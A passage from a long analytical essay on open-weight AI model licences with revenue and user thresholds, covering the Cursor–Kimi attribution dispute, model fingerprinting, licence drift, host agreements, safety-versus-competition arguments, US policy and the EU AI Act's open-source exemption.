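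The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to Moonshot's employees. VentureBeat credits Fynn, and the House committees also attribute it to an independent developer. Moonshot's staff seem to have confirmed what Fynn had found.

Cursor was almost certainly large enough for the label rule to apply. *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* puts its annual recurring revenue above 2 billion dollars, or roughly 167 million a month, against Moonshot's trigger of 20 million. Recurring revenue is projected from current subscriptions and can differ from reported revenue, but Cursor would still be over the trigger if the estimate were eight times too high. It was far below the other trigger, 100 million monthly users. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, gives it just over a million daily users. A clause that counted only users would not have covered Cursor,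 one of the biggest commercial products built on an open-weight model.

Du publicly asked Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell why the company had neither respected the licence nor paid fees. Other Moonshot employees joined in, and deepakness recalls in *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5* that several posted that Cursor had never asked them for a licence. A user in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* quoted the label clause in full and asked why the company hadn't followed it.

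The forum user had read the licence more carefully than Du. The K2.5 terms allow commercial use at any size without paying a fee or asking permission. Apart from the usual MIT notice, the public licence required Cursor only to display "Kimi K2.5" prominently on its user interface. WhyOps, a blog that followed the dispute, reported that the name appeared nowhere in the editor.

Moonshot's employees then deleted their posts. On 20 March Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed that Composer 2 had started from Kimi. Aman Sanger, another co-founder, admitted that it "was a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog" and promised to do better with the next model. Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor on the launch and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the host Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (reproduced in Willison,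 2026).

### What the partnership settled

The two companies stopped arguing, but Moonshot's statement did not mention the label. It addressed whether Cursor was allowed to use the model, which was never in doubt under the public licence. King of Computer Media adds that Moonshot confirmed the licence terms "are being complied with", but those words are not in the statement Willison reproduces.

Fireworks may have had its own contract with Moonshot, with terms for its customers that replaced the public licence. In that case Cursor might never have owed a label. The contract might instead have covered only hosting and payment, and left the label rule in place. The companies may also have reached a private agreement after the posts went up. The statement is in the present tense and gives no date for the partnership, so it is consistent with all three possibilities.

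deepakness and WhyOps both think that the arrangement existed from the start and that Moonshot's researchers simply didn't know about it. This seems the most likely explanation, since a host that was running reinforcement learning for a large customer would normally have its paperwork in order. It also suggests that a developer can misjudge a breach because it has lost track of its own contracts. Moonshot's researchers had correctly identified the model and had good reason to think that Cursor was over the threshold, yet they apparently did not know what their own company had agreed with Fireworks.

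Cursor has since been open about where the model came from. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush names Kimi K2.5 as the base and thanks the team behind it. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, lists the same base for Composer 2.5, so Sanger kept the promise. But the clause requires a prominent display on the product's user interface, and people can use the editor without opening a research post or a product page. VentureBeat acknowledges that Cursor may not have met the attribution terms at first. In those statements, neither company explains whether the editor itself needs the label.

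Supporters of the clause can fairly claim some credit for the outcome. The written threshold gave critics a specific rule to quote, so they could accuse Cursor of breaking a licence term rather than of bad manners. Cursor named its base model within about a day, without anyone having to hire a lawyer.

The same thing might have happened without the clause, though. King of Computer Media compares it to the case of Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, which presented a model of about 700 billion parameters as its own work until people identified it as a version of DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek's licence had no size threshold. Both companies were embarrassed because they had passed off someone else's model as their own, which can happen to a company of any size. Sanger's apology was for leaving Kimi out of a blog post and did not mention the licence.

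The discovery also depended on luck. If Cursor had blocked interception as it did with Composer 1.5, or had renamed the model, Fynn would have seen nothing. Moonshot could still have tested the tokenizer, but it would have needed a reason to suspect this product among thousands. The case is decent evidence that publicity can push a well-known company to act once someone has exposed it, but poor evidence of how often companies are exposed. It also leaves open whether a court would have ordered Cursor to display the name.

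Moonshot's hold over Cursor may not last long, because a label duty ends when the company stops using the model. Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* suggests that Cursor may soon stop relying on Moonshot's models.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

A developer that expects licence breaches can prepare by marking the model before release. McDuff and colleagues suggest that fingerprinting and watermarking could provide a basis for tracking such breaches.

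A developer fingerprints a language model by training it to give a fixed, unlikely answer to a secret prompt. Suppose Moonshot trained Kimi to answer a nonsense phrase with the name of a particular river. If Larkfield, the invented note-taking company, later launched an assistant that gave the same answer, Moonshot could be fairly sure that the assistant was built on Kimi. This is better evidence than a matching tokenizer, because nobody would reproduce the answer by accident and the published files don't reveal it.

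The test can fail even when a product is built on Kimi. Larkfield's app might wrap every prompt in its own instructions, or accept only requests about notes. Long retraining can remove a fingerprint, and Cursor did most of the training of Composer 2 itself. Once Moonshot has used the phrase, it is also in Larkfield's logs, where an engineer could find it and train the model to stop giving the expected answer. A failed test therefore shows very little. A successful one shows that the product descends from Kimi, but Moonshot would still need other evidence of Larkfield's revenue.

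A watermark marks what the model produces. For text, the usual method is to adjust the choice of each next word slightly so that a long passage contains a statistical pattern, which readers don't notice but a program can detect. The software that runs the model normally makes these adjustments. This works well for a company that serves its own model, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run them with different software and leave the pattern out. Researchers have trained watermarks into the weights of some image generators, and removing those takes more skill.

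Unlike the other methods, watermarks can connect a model to a particular harm. If a fake photograph of a politician contains an image generator's mark, that generator probably made it. The developer then knows which model was used and what it was used for, but not who used it.

### Why purpose is harder to see than size

None of these techniques would reveal that a hospital is using a model to write discharge letters, or that a police force is using the same model for surveillance. Both use the same weights, and the prompts that differ stay on the users' machines. McDuff and colleagues report that people check compliance with ordinary open-source licences through automatic code scans, manual reviews, and reports from other programmers. A scan can detect that a program loads a restricted model, but it is much less likely to show how the program uses the model, which determines whether a use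 restriction has been breached.

Forbidden uses come to light mainly when the users publish them or when someone is harmed. The Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT on Llama described their military work in an academic paper, which led Reuters to report it. Uses that people intend to hide won't be found this way. Victims of harassment or fraud see the output, but they usually can't tell which model produced it and may not realise that a model was involved.

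McDuff and colleagues want people who notice a violation to have better ways to report it and get a response. They suggest monitoring sites like Open Source Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where people already discuss licence problems in public, and passing on what users report. This would help most with uses that many people can see, such as an app that generates fake news. It would also help small developers and universities, which McDuff and colleagues expect to struggle because they can't afford to track their own models. Cursor's users needed no special channel, but they were expert programmers with large audiences, and Moonshot was already watching.

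They argue more broadly that better tracking is now more urgent than better licence texts. If nobody can find violations, they argue, people will become cynical about the licences and violations may increase. They also think developers might respond by disabling a model's abilities in certain domains before release. A developer that removes an ability doesn't need to watch for its misuse, but legitimate users lose it too, and a determined user may be able to train it back in.

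More tracking would reduce privacy, a drawback largely missing from the argument for it. A developer would need some access to people's prompts to find out what they do with a downloaded model, and many companies choose open weights precisely to keep their data on their own systems. A threshold is less intrusive because an accountant can establish that a company has crossed it without reading any prompts.

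### How terms disappear downstream

Even a company that wants to comply may never see the clause. James Jewitt of Queen's University in Canada and several colleagues have measured how often licence terms are retained as models move from Hugging Face into applications on GitHub.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, use the term "license drift" for the loss of a model's licence terms in applications that use it. They searched GitHub for Python programs that named any of about 9,000 popular models, analysed the code to confirm that each program loaded the model, and compared the two licences. They judged that 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and an application broke the model's terms, mostly because the application had a permissive licence such as MIT in place of a restrictive one. Machine-learning licences, the group that includes OpenRAIL and the Llama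 licences, carried over in only 0.4% of cases.

The figure of 35.5% depends heavily on the rules that Jewitt and colleagues chose. When they applied the compatibility table behind the European Commission's licensing assistant to the same data, the rate was 3.2%. They argue that the table misses most violations because it was written for ordinary software and has no rules for use restrictions. That is a fair criticism, but their own rule may be too strict. A program that loads Llama by name typically downloads the weights from Hugging Face when it runs, so the programmer's MIT licence covers the programmer's own code and the model keeps its own licence. The true rate of violations is probably between the two figures.

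*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a smaller follow-up, traced complete chains from a training dataset through a model to an application. It found that machine-learning licences were kept in 4.2% of steps from model to application. This is ten times the earlier figure, but the samples differ because the newer study covers only models that declare their training data and counts an application once for each dataset behind its model. In both studies, the original label nearly always disappears. For BigCode's StarCoder, 314 of the 321 applications with a recognisable licence had dropped the model's licence category.

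Permissive licence labels do much better, surviving from one end of the chain to the other 95.1% of the time. But Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that 95.8% of models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD lacked the licence text. Among applications using a model with a proper copyright notice, only 5.75% kept that notice. Programmers evidently know how to include licence texts and notices, because 74.2% of the applications on GitHub had both for their own code.

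For a clause like Kimi K2's, omitting the licence text is worse than omitting a notice, because Moonshot added the label rule as an extra paragraph in an MIT licence. If someone re-uploads a fine-tuned K2, picks "MIT" from the menu and leaves out the licence file, the next user has nowhere to read the rule. That user's lawyers would see an ordinary MIT label and approve the model.

These studies measure the habits of people who share code in public, most of whom are far below any threshold. They don't report separate results for scale clauses, and a cloud company with a legal department probably checks model licences more carefully than a student does. The main risk for a scale clause is that a small company passes on a model without its licence terms before the model reaches a large company.

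An AI bill of materials, which lists the models and datasets inside a product, would help to find breaches. Two standard formats already exist, but Jewitt and colleagues found that nothing fills them in automatically. The House committees also recommend a bill of materials, to find Chinese models in American products. If companies had to publish these lists, Moonshot and Alibaba could use them to find out who uses their models, though the committees presumably don't intend this.

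### Takedown notices

When a developer finds a copy it objects to, the quickest option is usually to complain to the website that hosts it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law Meta relied on when the first LLaMA leaked, protects a website from liability for its users' infringement if it promptly removes material after a proper notice. Most sites therefore remove the material first. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the site must restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the developer has gone to court.

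Counter-notices were awkward for Meta because it would have had to sue anyone who objected and argue that it owned copyright in the weights. The sender of a notice can also be liable for a claim it knows to be false, which is another reason for caution while it is unclear whether anyone owns copyright in weights.

A notice works better when the ownership is clear. Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, circulated as AI training data under an MIT label, although no rights holder had agreed to it. Jewitt and colleagues recount how the Danish Rights Alliance, which acts for publishers and other rights holders, forced its withdrawal in 2023. The notice stopped new downloads but did not affect the models that several companies had already trained on the books.

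Takedowns do little to enforce a scale clause, because large companies rarely need a public copy after the first download and run the model on private servers, where no website can remove it. Notices are more useful against small intermediaries, for example to make them replace wrongly labelled uploads with copies that include the full licence.

### What repositories and hosts can do

Jewitt and colleagues advise developers who need compliance not to rely on licence labels alone, and to add contracts or gated access. On Hugging Face, a developer can gate a model so that people must identify themselves and accept the terms before downloading it. This gives the developer a list of names and makes it harder for those people to deny having seen the licence. The list doesn't show how large a company is or what it does with the model, and an engineer may sign up with a personal email address. It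 also leaves out people who get the model from someone else's upload.

Hosts know much more about how a model is used. Fireworks stored the model that Cursor had trained, ran it for Cursor's users and billed Cursor, so it could tell which model Cursor used and how heavily. A host can in principle also see prompts, although business customers often insist that it not keep or read them. The host can suspend an account within minutes. Moonshot explained Cursor's use of its model by citing its own arrangement with Fireworks.

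A clause aimed at hosts, such as the one in the Kimi K3 licence, is easier to police than most. A company can build K3 into a product without disclosing it, but a host can hardly sell access to K3 without telling customers that it offers the model. Moonshot can check the large hosts' public catalogues and see whether it has an agreement with each host. Smaller hosts are harder to police because many are private companies, and Moonshot would have to guess whether they earn more than 20 million dollars a year.

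Hosts have little reason to volunteer information about their customers, who could move to a competitor. Moonshot would need a contract that obliges the host to report. Usage data and audits were among the points still open in its early talks with the large cloud companies. A customer that wants to avoid such reporting can rent bare machines and install the model itself. The cloud company then sees that the customer is using a lot of chips but has no particular reason to know which model is running on them.

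## Whether the clauses serve safety or competition

Large hosts have good reason to comply with the Kimi K3 terms, since they can't sell the model without advertising it, but that doesn't show what their compliance achieves. Developers rarely explain their thresholds, and one that wanted to hold back its rivals might well cite responsibility instead. A clause's effects are therefore a better guide than its stated purpose to whether it serves safety or competition. The main questions are whom the clause covers, what it requires of them, and what changed afterwards.

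A clause that served safety would apply to the companies whose use of the model could do the most harm and require them to run it more carefully, which should reduce the harm. A clause that served the developer's business would apply to its competitors or the companies that resell its work, and require them to pay, advertise the developer or not use the model. A clause's effect is the hardest part to establish, because we can only guess what would have happened without it. If the developer would otherwise have kept the weights private, even strict terms may leave most people better off.

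A revenue clause may preserve competition among model developers by helping a small developer survive, but it may also weaken competition among the hosts that sell that developer's model.

### The companies above 700 million users

The companies that needed Meta's permission to use Llama 2 in July 2023 were social networks and messaging apps such as Snapchat, makers of phone and computer software such as Apple, and Amazon, with its online shop and cloud business. Most competed with Meta for people's attention, for advertising or in AI.

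The list of companies above the threshold included no hospital group, bank or weapons maker. It also left out OpenAI, because ChatGPT still had far too few users. A rule meant to supervise the companies that could bring a language model to the most people would have covered OpenAI first.

The clause looks commercial, since Meta did not tie its permission to any safety standard. It probably did the market little harm. Microsoft and Amazon lost nothing visible, since both offered Llama 2 from the start. Google and Tencent built their own models and would probably have managed without Llama. Snap and Telegram may have lost more, but within two years they could choose among strong models whose licences set no user threshold.

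### Kimi K3 and its hosts

Moonshot's clause reaches much further into its market. Interconnected, a blog on technology and geopolitics, calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" and estimates that almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it, from Amazon down to the newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Most hosts therefore need an agreement with Moonshot. Customers can't easily avoid these hosts. Analysts expect few customers to run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on their own machines, according to *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, an August 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

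The agreements are mostly private. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that Moonshot wanted a revenue share of up to 30% from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and had signed some smaller cloud platforms on similar terms. Chinasoft, a Chinese IT company, disclosed a revenue-sharing agreement in July but not the split. No deal with any of the three large clouds has been reported. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* notes that such a deal would reverse the usual arrangement, in which the platform takes a cut and the developer gets the rest. Billing is also awkward, because the platform counts the tokens it has to pay for.

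Databricks, an American data software company that hosts Kimi models, has published the terms it passes on to customers. They forbid customers to use the models or their outputs to build or improve anything that competes with those models, and a customer who does so can lose access. Moonshot's public licence contains no such ban, so someone who downloads K3 may train a rival model on its answers.

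The ban presumably comes from Moonshot, since Databricks also sells access to competing models and has little reason of its own to protect Kimi. It resembles the term that Meta dropped from the Llama licence in 2024. The ban is a little awkward for Moonshot because American officials accuse the company of using Anthropic's Fable model to help create K3. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance.

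In April 2026 Microsoft sold an earlier Kimi model, K2.6, directly. Its product page, *Kimi-K2.6* (2026), promised "no third-party dependencies". K3 came to the same platform in July, but through the host Fireworks AI. Fireworks runs the model while Microsoft handles purchasing, logins and billing, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3* describes the K3 service as a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems.

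The licence is a likely reason for the change. If Fireworks is one of Moonshot's certified partners, Microsoft can offer K3 without its own agreement. Microsoft may also have wanted some distance from Moonshot because the US Treasury Secretary was talking about blacklisting the company that month.

### What happened to prices

In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) counted seven hosts on OpenRouter on 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights. OpenRouter is a marketplace that sends each customer's request to one of several hosts. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so it looked as though Moonshot had set the price for everyone.

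But hosts often match the developer's price without any such agreement. Moonshot released K2.6 before it began to require agreements, and Microsoft (2026) priced the model at 95 cents for input and 4 dollars for output, the same as Moonshot's own service. *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers*, a page on the small price-tracking site Token Monopoly, lists seven other hosts that also matched Moonshot's price.

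By late November, Moonshot AI's K3 page on OpenRouter listed 28 offers from 19 hosts, because some hosts also sell a faster version at a higher price. Only ten offers were still priced at exactly $3 and $15.

The table shows the bill for a month in which a customer sends 150 million input tokens and receives 30 million output tokens. The figures for the older models come from Token Monopoly, including its page *Best value Kimi K2.5 API providers*, and the K3 bills are calculated from OpenRouter's prices.

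| Model | What the licence requires of a large host | Hosts listed | Bill at Moonshot's price | Cheapest bill | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | At most a label | 19 | $180 | $117 | 35% |
| Kimi K2.6 | At most a label | 22 | $263 | $204 | 22% |
| Kimi K3, late November | A separate agreement | 19 | $900 | $329 | 63% |

The K3 saving is smaller in practice because hosts charge less for input they have just processed, such as a long document that a customer keeps asking about. Moonshot charges 30 cents per million tokens for this repeated input. If 90% of the input is repeated, which is about normal for K3 on OpenRouter, the bill falls to about $536 at Moonshot's price and $310 at the cheapest host's, a saving of 42%. That is still larger than the saving on either older model at list prices.

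The cheap offers also attract many customers. The nine offers priced below 50 cents per million tokens of new input handled about 59% of the K3 traffic on OpenRouter, while the ten at Moonshot's price handled about 34%. The host with the lowest bill was also one of the faster ones.

Price competition among K3 hosts therefore continued despite the clause, at least on this marketplace. Some of the cheap hosts may be too small to need an agreement, or Moonshot may have given them easier terms than it wants from Microsoft. Hosts may also have found cheaper ways to run the model since July, and a few may be ignoring the licence. Public prices don't show which of these explanations apply.

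Customers may still be paying something for the clause. A host that owes Moonshot 30% of its revenue has to charge 10 dollars to keep 7, so prices would probably be even lower if Moonshot asked for nothing. A host below the threshold keeps all 10 dollars, which gives small hosts an advantage that they lose all at once when they grow past 20 million dollars. The best way to measure the cost to customers would be to compare K3's prices with those of a model of similar size and age under the MIT licence, sold by the same hosts.

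### The developers' case

Developers argue that if other companies can resell a model without paying, nobody will be able to afford to train and release the next one. Moonshot could not easily have done all the selling itself. Interconnected points out that the company has few chips for serving customers and had to pause new sign-ups after K3's launch. Some customers refuse to send confidential data to a Chinese company. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest. The company became known in the United States only after it began to publish weights, so it now lets other companies do much of the selling and asks them for a share.

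MiniMax reacted more severely to the same problem. *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, a blog post by the AI practitioner behind Old Zhang's AI Learning, traces the change to a price war. The Chinese cloud businesses Volcano Engine, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud had begun selling cheap coding subscriptions that ran on open models. These subscriptions took customers from the developers that had trained the models, and badly run copies of the models also hurt those developers' reputations.

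MiniMax's April 2026 licence for M2.7 required written permission and a "Built with MiniMax M2.7" notice for any commercial use, including paid products, commercial use of APIs and deploying fine-tuned versions for business. Ollama, whose software runs open models, got a commercial licence before it offered M2.7 in its cloud.

Taken literally, the ban applied not only to cloud companies but also to programmers who ran M2.7 on their own machines to write an app for sale. After developers objected, Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, said that this was "absolutely allowed and free", and the company added a section permitting personal use, including coding and building applications. It is still unclear whether programmers who do this for an employer are making "personal" use of the model.

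Two months later MiniMax released M3 with a threshold of $20 million for the product that uses the model. This scale clause was looser than M2.7's terms because it exempted small businesses, but it still applied to the cloud companies that MiniMax was worried about.

Alibaba's behaviour supports the developers more directly. The company had kept the weights of its strongest models, the Max line, private since the line began in January 2025. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* interprets this as a preference for revenue over reach. In August 2026 Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max with its 50-million-dollar clause. Similarly, Meta's Muse Spark was closed in April but had an open version with a revenue threshold by October. Without scale clauses, the two companies might not have released the weights of these models.

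There is evidence against the developers' case too. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai released strong models under MIT or Apache 2.0 for about two years without charging hosts. Moonshot raised more than 2 billion dollars in May 2026, two months before K3, so investors were willing to fund its open releases before hosts had to pay. The House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee say state support helped Chinese developers afford open releases. They found that the leading developers run heavy losses, which state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help them sustain.

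Much of an open release's usefulness to other people also comes from free resale. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* acknowledges that few teams can run a model of that size, and predicts that the benefit will come through hosts that compete on price and through smaller models distilled from it. Alibaba's clause requires some of those hosts to pay.

The argument also depends on where the developer sets the threshold. Moonshot has a clear reason to want a share from Amazon, which could sell K3 on an enormous scale. It is less clear why a host with 21 million dollars of revenue should need permission from Moonshot, which was preparing to list its shares at a valuation of 30 billion, according to The Next Web. Z.ai's threshold of 10 billion dollars applies to the large cloud providers and leaves nearly every independent host free to compete.

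### How size could matter for safety

The more a model is used, the more mistakes it makes. Suppose a model gives dangerously wrong advice once in every 100,000 exchanges. A shop whose assistant handles 80 exchanges a day would see this happen about once every three and a half years. An assistant like Airbnb's, which handled about 80,000 exchanges a day, would give such advice almost daily. The larger company exposes far more people to the same fault without being any more careless than the shop. It also sees enough cases to notice a pattern and can afford to pay someone to fix the fault.

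Large hosts can also monitor use. Databricks advertises full logs, controls over who may use K3, and safety checks on every request and response.

K3's size gives hosts more control over who uses it. Anyone can run a small model at home, but people who can't afford the hardware for K3 have to rent access from a company that can close their account. A clause aimed at hosts therefore has the most potential for the largest models. Those are also the models developers attach such clauses to, though probably for commercial reasons.

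Moonshot could use its agreements to set safety duties for hosts, such as keeping K3's refusals in place, suspending customers who try to write malware and reporting serious incidents. The ban on building competitors suggests that Moonshot can already influence what hosts tell their customers. Moonshot could also require hosts to pass a safety test to become "certified inference partners", a status for which the licence gives no criteria. Customers of these partners are exempt from the licence's commercial duties, so large customers would have a reason to choose a host that had passed.

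### What the agreements require so far

No agreement with duties of this kind appears to be public. K3's licence requires users to obey the law, and its other terms cover copyright notices, payment and the label. Databricks' Kimi terms cover competing products, notices and the suspension of customers who break the rules. They do not mention malware, weapons or fraud, although Databricks' general customer agreement may. Moonshot's private agreements may contain more, but the reported disagreements in its talks with the large cloud providers all concern money and data.

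Z.ai's security review for GLM-5.3 comes closest to a safety requirement, but no host is known to have gone through it. The review would also apply to only a few very large hosts.

Databricks offers the same monitoring for every model on its platform, so the monitoring is not evidence that the K3 clause works. It also mainly serves the customer. Databricks promises not to retain the data and puts the logs in the same catalogue as the customer's other data. An employer could use the logs to find out what its staff do with K3, but there is no sign that Moonshot or a regulator would see them.

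A revenue share does little to improve this. Moonshot earns more when a host sells more tokens, whatever they are used for, so the payment gives it no reason to want strict hosts. It might still want them to protect its reputation, but it would have that reason without the clause.

### Dangerous uses by small users

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports that the House committees cite, the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for penetration testing, which normally means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The tool ran on a DeepSeek model. The harm came from how the attacker used the model, and no plausible threshold of users or revenue would have applied to someone without a product or customers.

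The committees also describe Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai. In September an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own. It was about as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US standards agency NIST called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. People can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

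That model was probably GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August. If so, its licence contains the most serious safety duty in any known scale clause, but the duty falls only on a few very large companies, and a small group that strips out the safeguards needs no review. Z.ai's other terms or the criminal law may forbid what the group does next, but the scale clause does not apply to it.

Revenue is a poor measure even of reach. A host that earned 19 million dollars a year, all of it from K3, would need no agreement. At Moonshot's list prices and the table's mix of input and output, it would process about 3.8 trillion tokens a year. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, that is about five million exchanges a day, more than 60 times as many as Airbnb's assistant handled.

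Supporters and critics of scale triggers tend to have different harms in mind. Bad medical advice, biased decisions and leaked customer data become more common as more people use a product, so the largest companies are a sensible place to start. But one capable user is enough for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A scale trigger could help prevent these only by making large hosts watch for such users, who could then move to a smaller host or rent their own machines.

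### When a download becomes a contract

Before K3, an American host could download a Kimi model and sell access to it without dealing with Moonshot. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, an export-control expert and former Biden administration official, who thinks it is unclear whether courts would let the government forbid this. Downloading open weights might count as a transfer of information, which would be exempt from the relevant controls.

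A host that signs a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot is doing business with a Chinese company. The Commerce Department could try to block the deal under a little-used rule on technology transactions with "foreign adversary" entities. If the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list that barred Americans from doing business with it, the host would have to end the contract. Interconnected argues that sharing revenue therefore makes the relationship easier to regulate.

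American politicians have been moving in that direction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might add Moonshot to a trade blacklist, but there has been no report that he did. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The two House committees published their report on 20 November, and the House Select Committee on China announced it under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

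In the committees' view, Chinese developers first win customers with low prices, then use the new licences to ask for payment once their models have become hard to replace. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the comparison with the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment spread through American networks before the government acted. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees add that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Hosts could offer the earlier Kimi models without an agreement with Moonshot, but the Chinese government could press Moonshot not to renew an agreement for K3.

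The developers can reasonably reply that many software companies begin to charge once their product is popular, and that Meta, an American company, uses nearly the same clause for Muse Spark Open. A threshold by itself is not evidence of a state plan. The committees' concern rests more on who the other party to the contract is.

The clause may even help people who distrust Moonshot. The committees complain that Chinese models are hard to trace inside American products, and an agreement at least identifies the host and leaves a record of payments. The label rule could also help. If Airbnb ran K3 on its own machines for customer support, it would probably have to show the name "Kimi K3" on screen, because its service earns far more than 20 million dollars a month. But Airbnb would need no agreement unless it also sold access to models, and it could avoid the label by getting K3 through a certified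 partner. Much of the use that worries the committees would therefore remain hard to trace.

Safety duties could make the political problem worse. If an agreement required hosts to report misuse to Moonshot, American hosts would have to tell a Chinese company what their customers were doing. The Next Web considers data access the issue most likely to decide the talks with the large cloud providers. Databricks avoids the problem by running K3 in the United States and keeping customers' data within its own platform, but this also means Moonshot learns little about how people use the model.

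Sanctions could also shift American use of K3 towards small hosts and private servers, where outsiders are least likely to notice misuse. Large American hosts would have to drop K3 because they could not lawfully keep the contract that the licence requires. Hosts below the 20 million dollar threshold and companies that use K3 internally need no contract, and if Harrell is right, the government might struggle to stop them.

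## How EU law and the open-source definition treat these restrictions

A scale clause can affect the developer's legal duties as well as its customers' rights. The EU's AI Act exempts some developers of open models from part of its paperwork, but not those that restrict large users. The Open Source Initiative also rejects such restrictions, on principles it adopted long before the Act. It rejects bans on dangerous uses too, whereas the EU may accept them in an open licence.

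### What the exemption covers

The Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, which is a model that can perform a wide range of tasks. The provider is usually the company that develops the model and first makes it available in the EU, even if the company is based elsewhere and charges nothing. When a developer uploads weights to Hugging Face, the provider is therefore the developer rather than Hugging Face.

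According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of an open-source model does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or write documentation for companies that build products on the model. A provider based outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative there.

The provider must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by finding and respecting the notices that copyright owners use to opt out of data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that these two duties remain because publishing a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use makes it fairly transparent but reveals little about the training data.

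Models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, get no exemption. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Providers of these models have all five duties and must also evaluate the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that an open licence does not sufficiently reduce the risks of the most powerful models.

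The exemption therefore has little influence on the licences of the largest models, to which developers most often attach scale clauses. If Kimi K3 counts as a model with systemic risk, Moonshot would have the same duties under a plain MIT licence. Even for a smaller model, the exemption only removes the duties to prepare some documents and appoint a representative, and a company hoping for a share of Amazon's revenue can probably do without that relief.

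### How the Commission reads a licence

The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a developer that disagrees with them will probably have to defend its position to the Commission.

The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer may require attribution, and may require people who pass the model on to use the same or comparable terms. The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

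- a limit to non-commercial or research use
- a ban on distributing the model
- a restriction that begins above a certain number of users, such as a duty to get another licence
- a duty to get a separate commercial licence for specific uses

A second test concerns money. A developer cannot claim the exemption if it charges for access, use, modification or distribution. The Commission gives the example of a model that is free for academics but requires payment for commercial use or for "use over a certain scale". This covers revenue thresholds, which the list above does not name. (Transactions between microenterprises, the EU's smallest class of business, don't count as monetisation.)

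Developers may still sell optional services alongside a free model. DeepSeek, for example, kept V4-Pro under the MIT licence while raising the peak-hour price of its API by 350%, according to 虎嗅网. Under the Commission's approach, this isn't monetisation of the model, because customers can run the weights themselves instead of paying for the API.

Collecting personal data counts as a form of payment unless the developer uses the data strictly for security and gains nothing commercially, which may affect gated downloads. A developer can check users' identities to keep a model secure if it doesn't unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin. It would lose the exemption if it collected the same names to sell products, and might also lose it if it collected them to find companies above a licence threshold, since that protects revenue rather than security.

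Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence must generally permit use for any purpose, but it may include "specific, safety-oriented terms" that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The terms must be proportionate to the risk and use objective criteria that don't unfairly target particular users. An earlier paragraph of the guidelines allows no restrictions on use except those about attribution and distribution, but the safety paragraph is more specific, so it is probably meant as an exception.

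A scale clause written for safety would have trouble meeting this test. The allowance covers restrictions on "applications or domains", which describe what someone does with the model, while a threshold depends on who the user is. Z.ai could argue that its security review covers the largest hosts because they pose the largest risk, but Z.ai alone decides what the review contains, so it is hard to call the review an objective criterion. The Commission does not discuss a clause that leaves everyone free to use the model and only adds a safety duty for users above a certain size.

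### Llama 4, Kimi and a RAIL licence

Llama 4 fails the test because Meta's threshold of 700 million users is almost exactly the Commission's example. The whole release fails, even though nearly every licensee is below the threshold. Meta's ban on military use might pass as a safety term on its own, but Meta's case-by-case exceptions make the criteria less objective. Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply because Llama 4 came out in April 2025, and that deadline applies to any model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

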